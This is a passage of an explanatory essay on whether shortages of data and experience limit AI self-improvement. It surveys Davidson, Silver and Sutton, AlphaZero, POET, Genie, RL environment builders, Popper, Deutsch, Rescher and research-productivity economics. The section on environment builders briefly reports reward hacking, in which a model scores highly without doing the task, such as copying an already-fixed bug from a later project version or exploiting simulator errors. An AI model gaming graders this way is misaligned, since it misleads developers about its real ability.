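Three hundred years of recordings is ample for a learner as good as a person, who might need three years to master a trade. For a learner that needed 100,000 times as much data as a person, the same recordings would be equivalent to little more than a day's practice, and for one that needed 1,000 times as much, about four months. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the explosion will already have closed this gap.

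Recordings also can't fully replace experience. They show what an expert did, but rarely what would have happened if the expert had acted differently, and four months of an accountant's work may leave out the end of the tax year. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI companies, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts already limits his work. He said of attempts to go faster with current methods, "you'll just produce slop". Davidson could agree about current methods, since his plan uses later ones.

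He worries more that firms will refuse to hand over the data. A company's knowledge of its own work often keeps competitors out. If it lets an AI company train on that knowledge, its rivals can buy the resulting AI. Firms selling AI to businesses now commonly promise never to train on customers' data.

Davidson answers that an AI company could pay more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in its own shares, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy than to the firm. Alternatively, it could train a model for that firm alone, so that the firm's secrets stay inside. The second plan is more convincing because the firm gives up less, but the AI learns more slowly because it cannot pool what it learns across firms.

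The first plan can fail even when everyone would gain from it, as Davidson shows with a made-up sandwich industry. Bread, butter and cheese companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, and the holdout takes $4 of that because everyone needs what it has. The two sellers share the remaining $1, down from the $2 they earned between them before. If all three sell and split the $9 equally, each gets $3, which is less than the $4 it would get as the only holdout. Without an agreement that binds them all, all three might refuse to sell.

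Firms might also distrust the AI company's promises, employees might resist training their replacements, and laws on customer data could cause delays. Davidson expects a deal anyway, mainly because once one firm in an industry adopts AI, its competitors can't hold out for long. That argument is weaker for hospitals, government offices and regulated monopolies, which don't go out of business if they adopt slowly, and he limits his guess of about a year to competitive industries.

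### When a handicap stops acceleration

Davidson treats the loss of human data as a constant handicap, which delays progress but doesn't stop it from accelerating. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose AI improves in steps of equal size. The first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, because better AI does faster research. If a first step takes *T* months and each step takes *q* times as long as the last, with *q* below one, then all the steps together, however many there are, take

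*T* / (1 − *q*).

Here the total is 12 / 0.3, or 40 months. A constant handicap that makes every step 1.5 times as long raises the first step to 18 months and the total to 60, but each step is still 0.7 times as long as the last.

If the handicap starts at 1.5 and grows 1.5-fold at every step, each step takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the last, so acceleration ends.

| Step | No handicap | Constant handicap | Growing handicap |
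|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 21.9 |
| All steps | 40 | 60 | no limit |

With these numbers, progress accelerates only if the handicap grows less than about 1.43-fold per step (1 / 0.7). Just below that limit, the acceleration makes little difference. If the handicap grows 1.4-fold, each step takes 0.98 times as long as the last, and the total is 900 months, or 75 years.

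If every step also needed a fixed three months to collect data from the world, steps would get shorter but never fall below three months, however fast the research became. Davidson largely avoids this limit in the second phase by assuming that the AI can make its data inside the company. If each round of AI research needs fresh results from outside, the limit would still apply.

His argument for a constant handicap is sound as far as it goes. He also considers a case in which the loss of human data helps acceleration. Data may already have been getting harder to improve as it approached the human ceiling, which would have slowed past progress a little each year. Past the ceiling, that drag would disappear. He thinks a single change at the ceiling is more likely, but neither version shows that the effort of making good data from scratch stays constant as the AI improves. Each new generation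 might need problems that are harder to invent and slower to check.

The figure of 0.7 is also an assumption. Davidson and Daniel Eth (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from past progress that the gains from automated research could outweigh its growing difficulty. But according to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, accounting for limited computation cuts the estimated returns to research about threefold, below the level needed for acceleration. If that is right, each step takes longer than the last even with no shortage of data.

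Researchers might learn which kind of handicap applies by measuring several successive steps with the same tests and recording how much computation and human help went into each. The same work on experiments suggests measuring separately how much of a software gain comes from data, which would help to distinguish a data handicap from ordinary difficulty. Researchers could test the paradigm tax more directly by removing every mention of a known technique from a model's training text, giving the model only the original paper, and comparing its work with that of a model that had read everything. If the difference shrank from one generation of models to the next, that would mean the tax was falling.

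Reinforcement learning may provide less information per token as AI systems take on longer tasks. A task that a system either passes or fails yields at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, training on the longest chains of reasoning may have yielded less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. The paper cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of tasks AI models could complete doubled every seven months. In one test, METR allowed OpenAI's model o3 about 16 million tokens for each task. If tasks keep getting longer and the only feedback comes at the end, each doubling in length halves the information per token.

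Davidson's remedy is to reward intermediate steps as well as the result, which he expects to produce a large one-time increase in data. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the tasks lengthen afterwards and on whether people or machines can tell good intermediate steps from bad ones in work that nobody has done before.

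## The view that AI systems can generate their own experience

Davidson's plan is to build a learner that needs little new data. Another answer to the shortage is to have AI systems produce far more data by acting and observing what happens, and then learn from it. The best-known case for this is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They predict that experience will eventually "dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems".

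They say that in mathematics, coding and science, AI companies have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve an already strong system. Human data also can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered. They conclude that imitating humans can make a system competent at many things, but probably not superhuman in many important fields. A fixed procedure for making synthetic data would not help for long, because an improving learner would outgrow it, so they want data that gets better as the learner does.

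The point about undiscovered theorems is weaker than it seems, because a theorem that appears in no textbook may still follow from what the textbooks contain, and a system that had learned only from them might find it by reasoning. The point is stronger for facts about the world that nobody has measured.

### Four proposed changes

Silver and Sutton propose changes to the experience, actions, rewards and planning of AI agents, which are systems that act to pursue goals. An agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. Their example is a health assistant that follows a user's sleep, exercise and diet and adjusts its advice as trends appear. This resembles the on-the-job learning that Patel says language models lack. Besides talking, an agent would run code, operate software through the same screens that people use, and control instruments such as a telescope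 or a laboratory's robotic arm.

Silver and Sutton's argument depends most on the change in rewards. AI companies often train a model on an expert's opinion of its answer, given before anyone has acted on the answer. If the expert fails to see that an unusual idea is good, the model never learns to produce such ideas, so the expert's judgement limits how good the model can become. Silver and Sutton would instead use what they call grounded rewards, which are based on measured consequences. They would judge a cake recipe by asking somebody who ate the cake. For a user who wanted to get fitter, a second network could turn that goal into a mixture of heart rate, sleep and step counts, and adjust the mixture over time according to how satisfied the user was.

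Finally, agents would plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and would not have to think in human language. Silver and Sutton point out that a system trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms. People moved beyond such explanations by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think an AI system would have to do the same.

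These proposals put the agent in contact with the real world, so they are closer to Reed's position than the prediction about data suggests. Silver and Sutton accept that nobody can complete a drug trial overnight, and say that such delays may put "a natural brake" on self-improvement. The supply of experience could grow as fast as computing power only if the environments ran inside computers, and the best evidence that this can work comes from games.

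### How AlphaZero trained itself

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of each game and no examples of play. It began with a neural network whose settings were random, and improved by repeating five steps:

1. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.
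2. A search tries out sequences of moves from that position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, and that it has not yet tried often. The share of the search that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, **π**.
3. The program chooses a move using **π**, and carries on in this way for both players until the game ends.
4. The rules determine the result, *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
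5. Training adjusts the network so that *v* moves closer to *z* and **p** moves closer to **π**. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

The last step reduces a quantity called the loss,

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term measures how wrong the forecast was. If the player won, an estimate of 0.2 gives a term of 0.8², or 0.64, while an estimate of 0.9 gives 0.01. The second term is large when the search favoured a move to which the network had given a low probability. The third term discourages very large values of θ, which stands for all the network's settings.

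The network can improve without anyone labelling good moves, because a search that looks ahead usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to choose those moves without searching, and the next search uses the updated network.

The researchers used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The chess version played 44 million games in nine hours, or almost 1,400 a second. It overtook Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, after four hours. The fully trained version played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. The same algorithm, with a separate network for each game, beat the leading program for shogi (Japanese chess) by 90 games to 8. At Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

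AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its network had learned from practice which few positions were worth examining. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong, though "general" here means three board games.

### Proofs instead of games

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, applies a similar idea to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. The proof checker replaces the rules of the game, because it determines which steps are legal and whether the attempt succeeded.

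Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof started with human examples, about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. According to Silver and Sutton, it then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

In chess self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the player, so the difficulty adjusts itself. A program that proves theorems has no such opponent. It needs a supply of statements to prove, and it learns nothing from those that are far too hard for it. The proof checker can't choose which statements to try, because it accepts any correct proof, even of a trivial statement.

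Both systems need trials they can run by the million, rules exact enough that a simulated trial is as good as a real one, and a reliable way to score the results. Few other activities meet all three conditions. Drug trials are too slow, negotiations have no exact rules, and essays have no agreed score.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that reinforcement learning never progressed from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems. They expect grounded rewards to make this possible, but such rewards can still be slow and hard to interpret. A company's annual profit, for example, is a real consequence of its manager's decisions, but it is measured only once a year and reflects the combined effects of thousands of decisions and luck.

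### Generating the environments

Chess is also a single environment. A system that generated its own experience across many fields would need many environments, which researchers have tried to produce automatically.

In 2019, Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley built POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, at Uber AI Labs. The program starts with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. Periodically, it copies an existing course and alters it at random, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current walkers, and it prefers courses unlike those it already has. Each course has its own walker, which trains on it. The program also tests walkers on one another's courses, and if one does better than a course's own walker, it replaces that walker.

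In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on a bent knee. A copy learned to stand upright on a course with stumps, then replaced the original on flat ground, where it moved faster. POET's walkers eventually crossed courses that the same training method could not teach walkers to cross from scratch, or even through steadily harder versions of the same course. The designers had chosen the kinds of obstacle in advance, however, so POET could make a stump taller but could not create a new kind of obstacle.

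Learned world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change after an action, offer much more variety. The best known are Google DeepMind's Genie models, which generate a scene from a description and then draw each new view as the user moves. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that no game engine runs in the background, so the network itself has to predict how a ball rolls when someone bumps into it. Genie's researchers told heise online, in *Like 2021 with LLMs*, that the main uses they have in mind are robotics and disaster simulation.

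Genie 3, released to a small group in August 2025, kept a world consistent for several minutes and drew on up to a minute of earlier events, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds*. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) reports that agents could do little except move around, that the model reproduced real places inaccurately, and that interactions between several agents remained difficult. The Project Genie prototype, available to subscribers in early 2026, limited each world to 60 seconds, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie Prototype To Create Model Worlds*.

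The latest version, Genie 4, appeared in October 2026 with sound and characters that talk. It uses Google's Gemini models to keep the generated world consistent. *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) still describes it as an early research model and reports that longer sessions have noticeable visual faults. Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

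For training, the most important property of a generated world is how often it responds to an action as the real one would. Picture quality and session length don't measure this. AlphaZero's simulator follows the exact rules of chess, but a learned world contains mistakes, and reinforcement learning is good at finding them. If a cup in the generated world rises when a robot's hand passes near it, the robot will learn to move its hand near the cup instead of grasping it. One remedy is to base the simulation on a real task. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many simulated variations.

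Sutton, whose new company Oak Lab is trying to build agents that never stop learning, is doubtful about simulated worlds. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations by acting in the world.

### Agents that explore and write their own simulators

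An agent can also build a simulator while it acts. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player sees only a grid of colours and a list of legal actions. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level at least as efficiently as people do on their first attempt. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the game so far, and use it to plan their moves. This raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games from 13 to 95 per cent without changing the model.

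This greatly reduces the number of trials needed in the game itself, because the agent takes a few actions there and does the rest of its practice in its own program. The method works when the rules are short enough to write down. Menaged, Lior and colleagues (*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, 2026) tested whether language models could identify a hidden machine, a simple set of states and rules that accepts some strings of symbols and rejects others. The models could check whether the machine accepted a given string, or whether their current guess was right. Their performance fell sharply as the machine grew, and decades-old algorithms needed fewer queries. The Schema result came a month later and used newer models, but a model that did well on one set of hidden rules might still fail on a larger set.

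An agent also learns little from an environment if it keeps repeating the same few actions. At the start-up Induction Labs, David Li let a model choose what to explore in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), his method reached up to five times as many different situations. A new model trained on the results, with no human-supervised data at that stage, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test the new model had not trained on. A terminal suits this method unusually well because the computer runs each command at once and shows exactly what it does.

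In a similar experiment, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology left 13 agents on a virtual island for 30 hours without a goal. Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026) reports that the agents afterwards did better at some tasks and found strategies the researchers had not expected. In both experiments the agents chose their own experience, but people had supplied their environments, the terminal and the island.

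### Who builds the environments now

Commercial language models are usually trained this way too. They generate their own attempts, but experts still build many of the environments, tasks and scoring rules. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use such environments. A typical one is a copy of a spreadsheet program. The model has to turn raw sales figures into a summary by region, and an automatic grader compares its result with a correct one. Other environments imitate a travel site or a financial data terminal.

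A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. Each task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks if none of it went to the environments themselves.

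The people interviewed said the hard part was maintaining quality as production of environments grew. Money is not the main constraint, since AI companies spend far more on computation than on environments. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task, so a faulty $200 task can waste twelve times its price. One researcher complained that many copied websites had too many bugs to be useful.

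Their greatest worry about quality was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the project in which programmers had already fixed it. One founder said it took "many many iterations" to make a task secure. In chess, winning is the whole purpose, so a model can't score highly without playing well. But a grader for office work checks only what its author thought of, and more practice gives the model more chances to find what the author missed.

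Tasks also have to suit the model's current ability. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model succeeds *p* of the time, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴.

This comes to about 73 per cent when *p* is 2 per cent, but only 6 per cent when *p* is 0.1 per cent. One person suggested discarding a task once the model solves it in about 70 per cent of attempts. As a model improves, its old tasks therefore become too easy, and somebody has to replace them with harder ones. POET did this automatically for obstacle courses, where success was easy to measure.

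Companies have begun to automate the work for language models too. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) says that most research on generated tasks and environments has concentrated on work that a program can check, especially coding. To extend this research to finance, law, consulting and operations, where the product might be a memo or a chronology for a lawsuit, the company generated tasks and gave each its own reward. Training a freely available model this way raised its scores on six tests of office work by an average of 4.1 points. On the company's own set of tasks, the trained model outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and cost 13 cents a task, compared with $8.19.

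The 4.1-point gain is a better guide to the effect of the training than the comparison with Claude, because much of the model's ability came from the model it started from. The gain is modest, but it shows that automatic generation can work outside coding. However, the reward for a memo is still based on an opinion of the memo, not on what happened to a client who relied on it. By Silver and Sutton's argument, training on such opinions should have the same limit as training on an expert's. If they are right, generated environments will remove the limit on quantity sooner in coding than in law.

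### Starting without human data

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to pursue his own version of the idea. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to build a system that Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* calls a superlearner, which would discover everything from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs through experience. It would learn in "a world built to teach it", without training on human text or imitating people. This plan is more radical than Silver's essay with Sutton, in which they hoped to combine AlphaZero's capacity for discovery with the breadth that systems had gained from human data.

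Without that head start, early training is much harder. Two chess programs that move at random will still finish games, and sometimes one of them wins, so they have results to learn from at the start. An agent that acts at random in a complicated world might never repair an engine or prove a theorem, and so might never earn a reward for either. The world would have to include easier tasks that lead up to the difficult ones. If people design all of those tasks, they will again be supplying much of the teaching, though through tasks instead of text.

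Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed investment, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Its recruits include three people who worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. Google Cloud will supply the computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. The company has not yet published any results.

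## The view that knowledge can grow without limit

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a person gains knowledge by starting with a problem, guessing at a solution and then looking for faults in the guess. In his account, experience matters mainly at the last stage, where it exposes errors. He disagreed with the assumption behind the plans described so far, that knowledge is made from experience and so a learner with more experience should know more.

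### Conjecture and criticism

Popper argued from logic. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, because the next one may be black, but one black swan refutes the claim. Observations therefore can't prove a general theory, though they can eliminate it. He drew the growth of knowledge as a cycle,

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂,

in which a problem (P₁) prompts a tentative theory (TT), error elimination (EE) removes what is wrong with it, and a new problem (P₂) appears. The cycle has no final step.

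His favourite example was the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds (about a two-thousandth of a degree), twice as much as Newton's theory predicted. A handful of photographs of the eclipse provided strong evidence against Newton's theory. Astronomers had thousands of other photographs of stars, but neither these nor thousands more like them would have helped to choose between the two theories.

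Popper said less about where good guesses come from. The number of possible theories is unlimited, so a thinker who guessed blindly would make no progress. Einstein guessed well partly because he knew a great deal of physics, much of it based on earlier observations. A language model gets something similar from the published science in its training data.

### Matter, energy and evidence

In *The beginning of infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch (2011) builds on Popper's account to make a much larger claim, that explanations can keep improving forever, subject only to the laws of physics. Kagach explains in *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*, a guide to the book, that Deutsch applies the sequence of problem, guess and criticism to art, philosophy and mathematics as well as science.

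Much of this criticism needs no new experience. Deutsch rejects explanations that are easy to vary, meaning that their details could change without affecting what they explain. In Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter mourns for her daughter Persephone. A critic can reject this explanation without measuring anything, because another goddess with another grievance would explain winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is an explanation that is harder to vary, and it also implies that Australia has its summer during Europe's winter.

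Deutsch calls people universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. Similarly, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If Deutsch is right, a superintelligent AI might think faster and remember more than people do, but it would not have knowledge that people could never grasp.

The condition about time and memory matters in practice. Training a large language model takes roughly 10²⁵ calculations. A clerk with unlimited paper could do them all, but at one per second this would take over 300 quadrillion years. Universality therefore shows what a mind could eventually understand, but not whether it would do so in time to be useful.

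Deutsch also argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow, once they know how. His example in *The Beginning of Infinity* is a simple fusion reactor. Nobody can build one yet, but physicists are confident that it is possible. *How does the Universe create knowledge?*, a post on a physics forum, sets out his argument that creating the missing knowledge takes matter, energy and evidence, and points out that evidence for Newton's law of gravity falls on every square metre of the Earth's surface.

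The hardest case for the argument is the space between galaxies, which is cold, dark and nearly empty. At the universe's average density of ordinary matter, about one hydrogen atom in every four cubic metres, a cube as wide as Neptune's orbit would contain some 300 million tonnes of hydrogen. Hydrogen can fuel fusion, and light from distant galaxies constantly crosses the cube. Eliason's notes on the book quote Deutsch's remark that intergalactic space would kill him in seconds, while primeval Oxfordshire might take hours. People live comfortably in Oxfordshire because they learned to make clothes, houses and farms, and Deutsch thinks they could learn to live between the galaxies too.

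On this view, a shortage of experience is one more problem to solve, and better knowledge can reduce how much experience we need to answer a question. Doctors can test a new blood-pressure drug in weeks by measuring blood pressure, instead of waiting years to count strokes. This works because earlier researchers followed patients for decades and established the link between blood pressure and strokes. A similar early sign of slower ageing would greatly shorten the trials that Kelly considers unavoidable, but researchers would first have to find one and check that it was reliable.

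Kelly and Reed could accept nearly all of this, because Deutsch's claim that no problem is permanently out of reach is compatible with their claim that particular problems take a long time. Deutsch also uses "evidence" very broadly. Starlight between the galaxies carries information about stars but none about what commuters in Lagos would pay for a new bus service, so a researcher who needs that information has to collect it.

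### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Deutsch gives no way to measure whether a particular system's knowledge is still growing. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) draws on his book and proposes such a measure. It calls a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable.

The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, proofs or game strategies. The observer has seen the artifacts up to time *t* and uses them to predict the one that will appear at a later time *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how wrong that prediction is, and E stands for its average over any randomness in the system. The system is novel if

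for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

An observer who stopped learning at time *t* would always find something less predictable further ahead. The system is learnable if

for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Seeing more of the past always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static, in which each dot is equally likely to be black or white, fails the first test. The observer at first learns that half of the dots are black. After that, every frame is equally unpredictable, so later frames are never harder to predict than earlier ones. Now suppose that someone keeps switching the television to a new channel with an unrelated random pattern. The observer keeps being surprised, but the old channels give no clue to the next one, so the system fails the test of learnability.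 The definition therefore excludes both televisions, even though either could run for ever.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering could learn a great deal, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new in them. By the same reasoning, an AI whose discoveries became too difficult for people to follow would no longer be open-ended to human observers, even if it kept making discoveries.

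Systems can also be open-ended for a limited time. One example is AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its training program could choose from 25 billion task variants and favoured those from which AdA had most to learn. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports how AdA and human players performed on 30 hand-written tasks that were kept out of AdA's training. Both scored better as they repeated a task, and AdA's scores often rose at least as steeply as the humans' did, particularly over the first few attempts.

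A person watching AdA train would find its new abilities surprising and could make some sense of the order in which it acquired them. But the novelty began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of AdA's neural network, because the developers found that increasing either helped it handle a wider range of situations. They think that with ten times the computation, AdA would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended.

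The number of possible tasks is a poor guide to how many different skills they require. A ten-digit combination lock has ten billion settings but only one trick to learn, so even twenty-five billion variants may require few skills. This applies to the generated environments of the previous section, and Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off too, once its walkers can cross every terrain its settings allow.

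Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley, one of POET's designers, proposed four conditions in 2014 that evolution must meet to be open-ended, and these help to explain why such systems level off. Individuals must meet some minimum standard before they can reproduce. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that standard, as the first trees made it possible to live by climbing. Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world. Finally, the way the system represents individuals must not limit how complex they can become. AdA's training falls short mainly on the second condition, because the skills it learned did not add new tasks to the world.

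Hughes and colleagues also argue that today's language models are not open-ended, since an observer who could model their fixed training data would eventually stop being surprised by their output. They doubt that a dataset collected in advance could fix this, because the system has to respond to what it has already produced and to what its observer has already learned. They propose a cycle of hypothesis and experiment "based on a source of evidence", which returns to Popper's ideas.

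The definition makes the claim of endless growth precise but doesn't show that any system satisfies it. No finite record could show that, since a system may level off after the record ends. Surprise is also a poor measure of value. Hughes and colleagues leave the observer to choose what to predict, and worry that an open-ended system applied to mathematics might pursue obscure theorems that nobody wants.

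### More combinations than anyone can test

Another argument for endless growth is that new ideas often combine old ones. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman compares research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to get better ones. Each successful idea can be combined with others in turn, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas.

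A set of *n* ideas contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Suppose a field starts with 20 ideas, one pair in ten yields a useful new idea, and researchers test each pair only once. If they can test every untested pair in each round, the number of ideas grows by more each round. If they can test only 200 pairs a round, it grows by about 20 each round, while the number of untested pairs keeps rising.

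| Round | Ideas if researchers test every pair | Ideas if they test at most 200 pairs | Pairs still untested with the 200 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 190 |
| 1 | 39 | 39 | 551 |
| 2 | 94 | 59 | 1,321 |
| 3 | 457 | 79 | 2,491 |
| 4 | 10,439 | 99 | 4,061 |

Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by the supply of potential ideas than by people's ability to turn them into something usable. In the example, the field with limited testing never runs out of pairs to try and gains 20 ideas in every round after the first. Those 20 ideas increase its total by 51 per cent in the second round but by only 25 per cent in the fourth.

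AI could enormously raise the limit on testing for tests that involve running a program or checking a proof, but much less for those that involve growing a crop or treating a patient.

Even unlimited testing might improve the best idea only slowly. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) treats each idea as a random draw from a distribution in which very good ideas are very rare. For a standard distribution of this type, the best of *N* draws improves roughly as the logarithm of *N*. Ten ingredients, each either in or out, give 1,024 possible recipes, and 20 give about a million, but the best of the million is only about twice as good as the best of the thousand. Jones finds that combinations can still multiply fast enough to sustain exponential growth, provided that people try the recipes.

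### Rescher's logarithm

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought that a logarithm governs knowledge in general. His law, as Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* states it, is that knowledge grows only as the logarithm of the available information:

*K* = *c* log *I*.

Here *K* is knowledge, *I* is information and *c* is a constant. Every tenfold increase in information adds the same amount of knowledge. Going from a thousand reports to ten thousand adds as much knowledge as going from a million to ten million, although the second step takes a thousand times as many new reports. If information grows exponentially, knowledge grows linearly.

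Rescher counts information as knowledge only if people have organised it into a coherent system. In *Epistemetrics*, he names the law after the historian Edward Gibbon. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his evidence is that important innovations have continued at a roughly constant rate, even though 80 per cent of all the scientists who ever existed are alive now and the number of papers has grown enormously.

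The reviewer doubts that anyone can measure knowledge this way. Rescher uses the word "knowledge" differently from chapter to chapter, and he estimates an idea's importance partly from how often people cite it, though they may cite a bad idea to attack it. He also assumes that knowledge gets more complicated as it grows, but a new concept can remove old complications.

The review says that doubling knowledge takes four times the information. Under a logarithmic law, however, doubling knowledge means squaring the number inside the logarithm, which quadruples it only if that number is four. The square also depends on whether one counts in words or in books, so "doubling" knowledge means little here. The statement about tenfold increases holds in any unit.

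Rescher thought that every answer raises at least one further question and that there are always more facts than people can state, so he did not conclude that inquiry would end. In the review's summary, some fact must always remain unknown, but any particular fact could become known. Deutsch similarly says that problems are inevitable but that "no particular problem is inevitable". The two philosophers disagree far more about how many resources each advance will require than about whether advances will stop.

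### Chips and researchers

Rescher's law is hard to test because nobody has a unit of knowledge. Economists use practical results instead. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, assume that

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling roughly every two years, but by the end the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start to maintain that rate. Thorstad cites this eighteenfold fall in research productivity, about 7 per cent a year, as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

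Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* summarises two cases in which more research did not bring faster growth. Yields of major American crops rose by a steady 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort grew between 6 and 24 times, depending on the crop. Across the American economy, research effort has grown twentyfold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed.

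Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the chip result depends on what counts as one idea. Research productivity fell eighteenfold if an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose 64,197-fold if it adds a fixed number of transistors, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Bloom and colleagues use percentages for chips and crops, but switch to years of life saved in medicine. They admit that their definition is a convenience, and that a more accurate title might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

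Both calculations are correct, but they suit different questions. The percentage matters for whether progress will accelerate, since an intelligence explosion requires a rising percentage. The number of added transistors, which has been growing very rapidly, is enough to show that people are still learning to make better chips.

Guzey and colleagues also show how much the figure of 18 depends on its assumptions. It falls to 8 when Bloom and colleagues leave out research unrelated to semiconductors. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that semiconductors found twice as many other uses, which would lower the figure to 4. If the best people also left for fields like software, it might fall to 1. They call this a hypothetical exercise and think it very unlikely that the true figure is 1. The chip evidence therefore supports a decline, but not the precise size that people usually quote.

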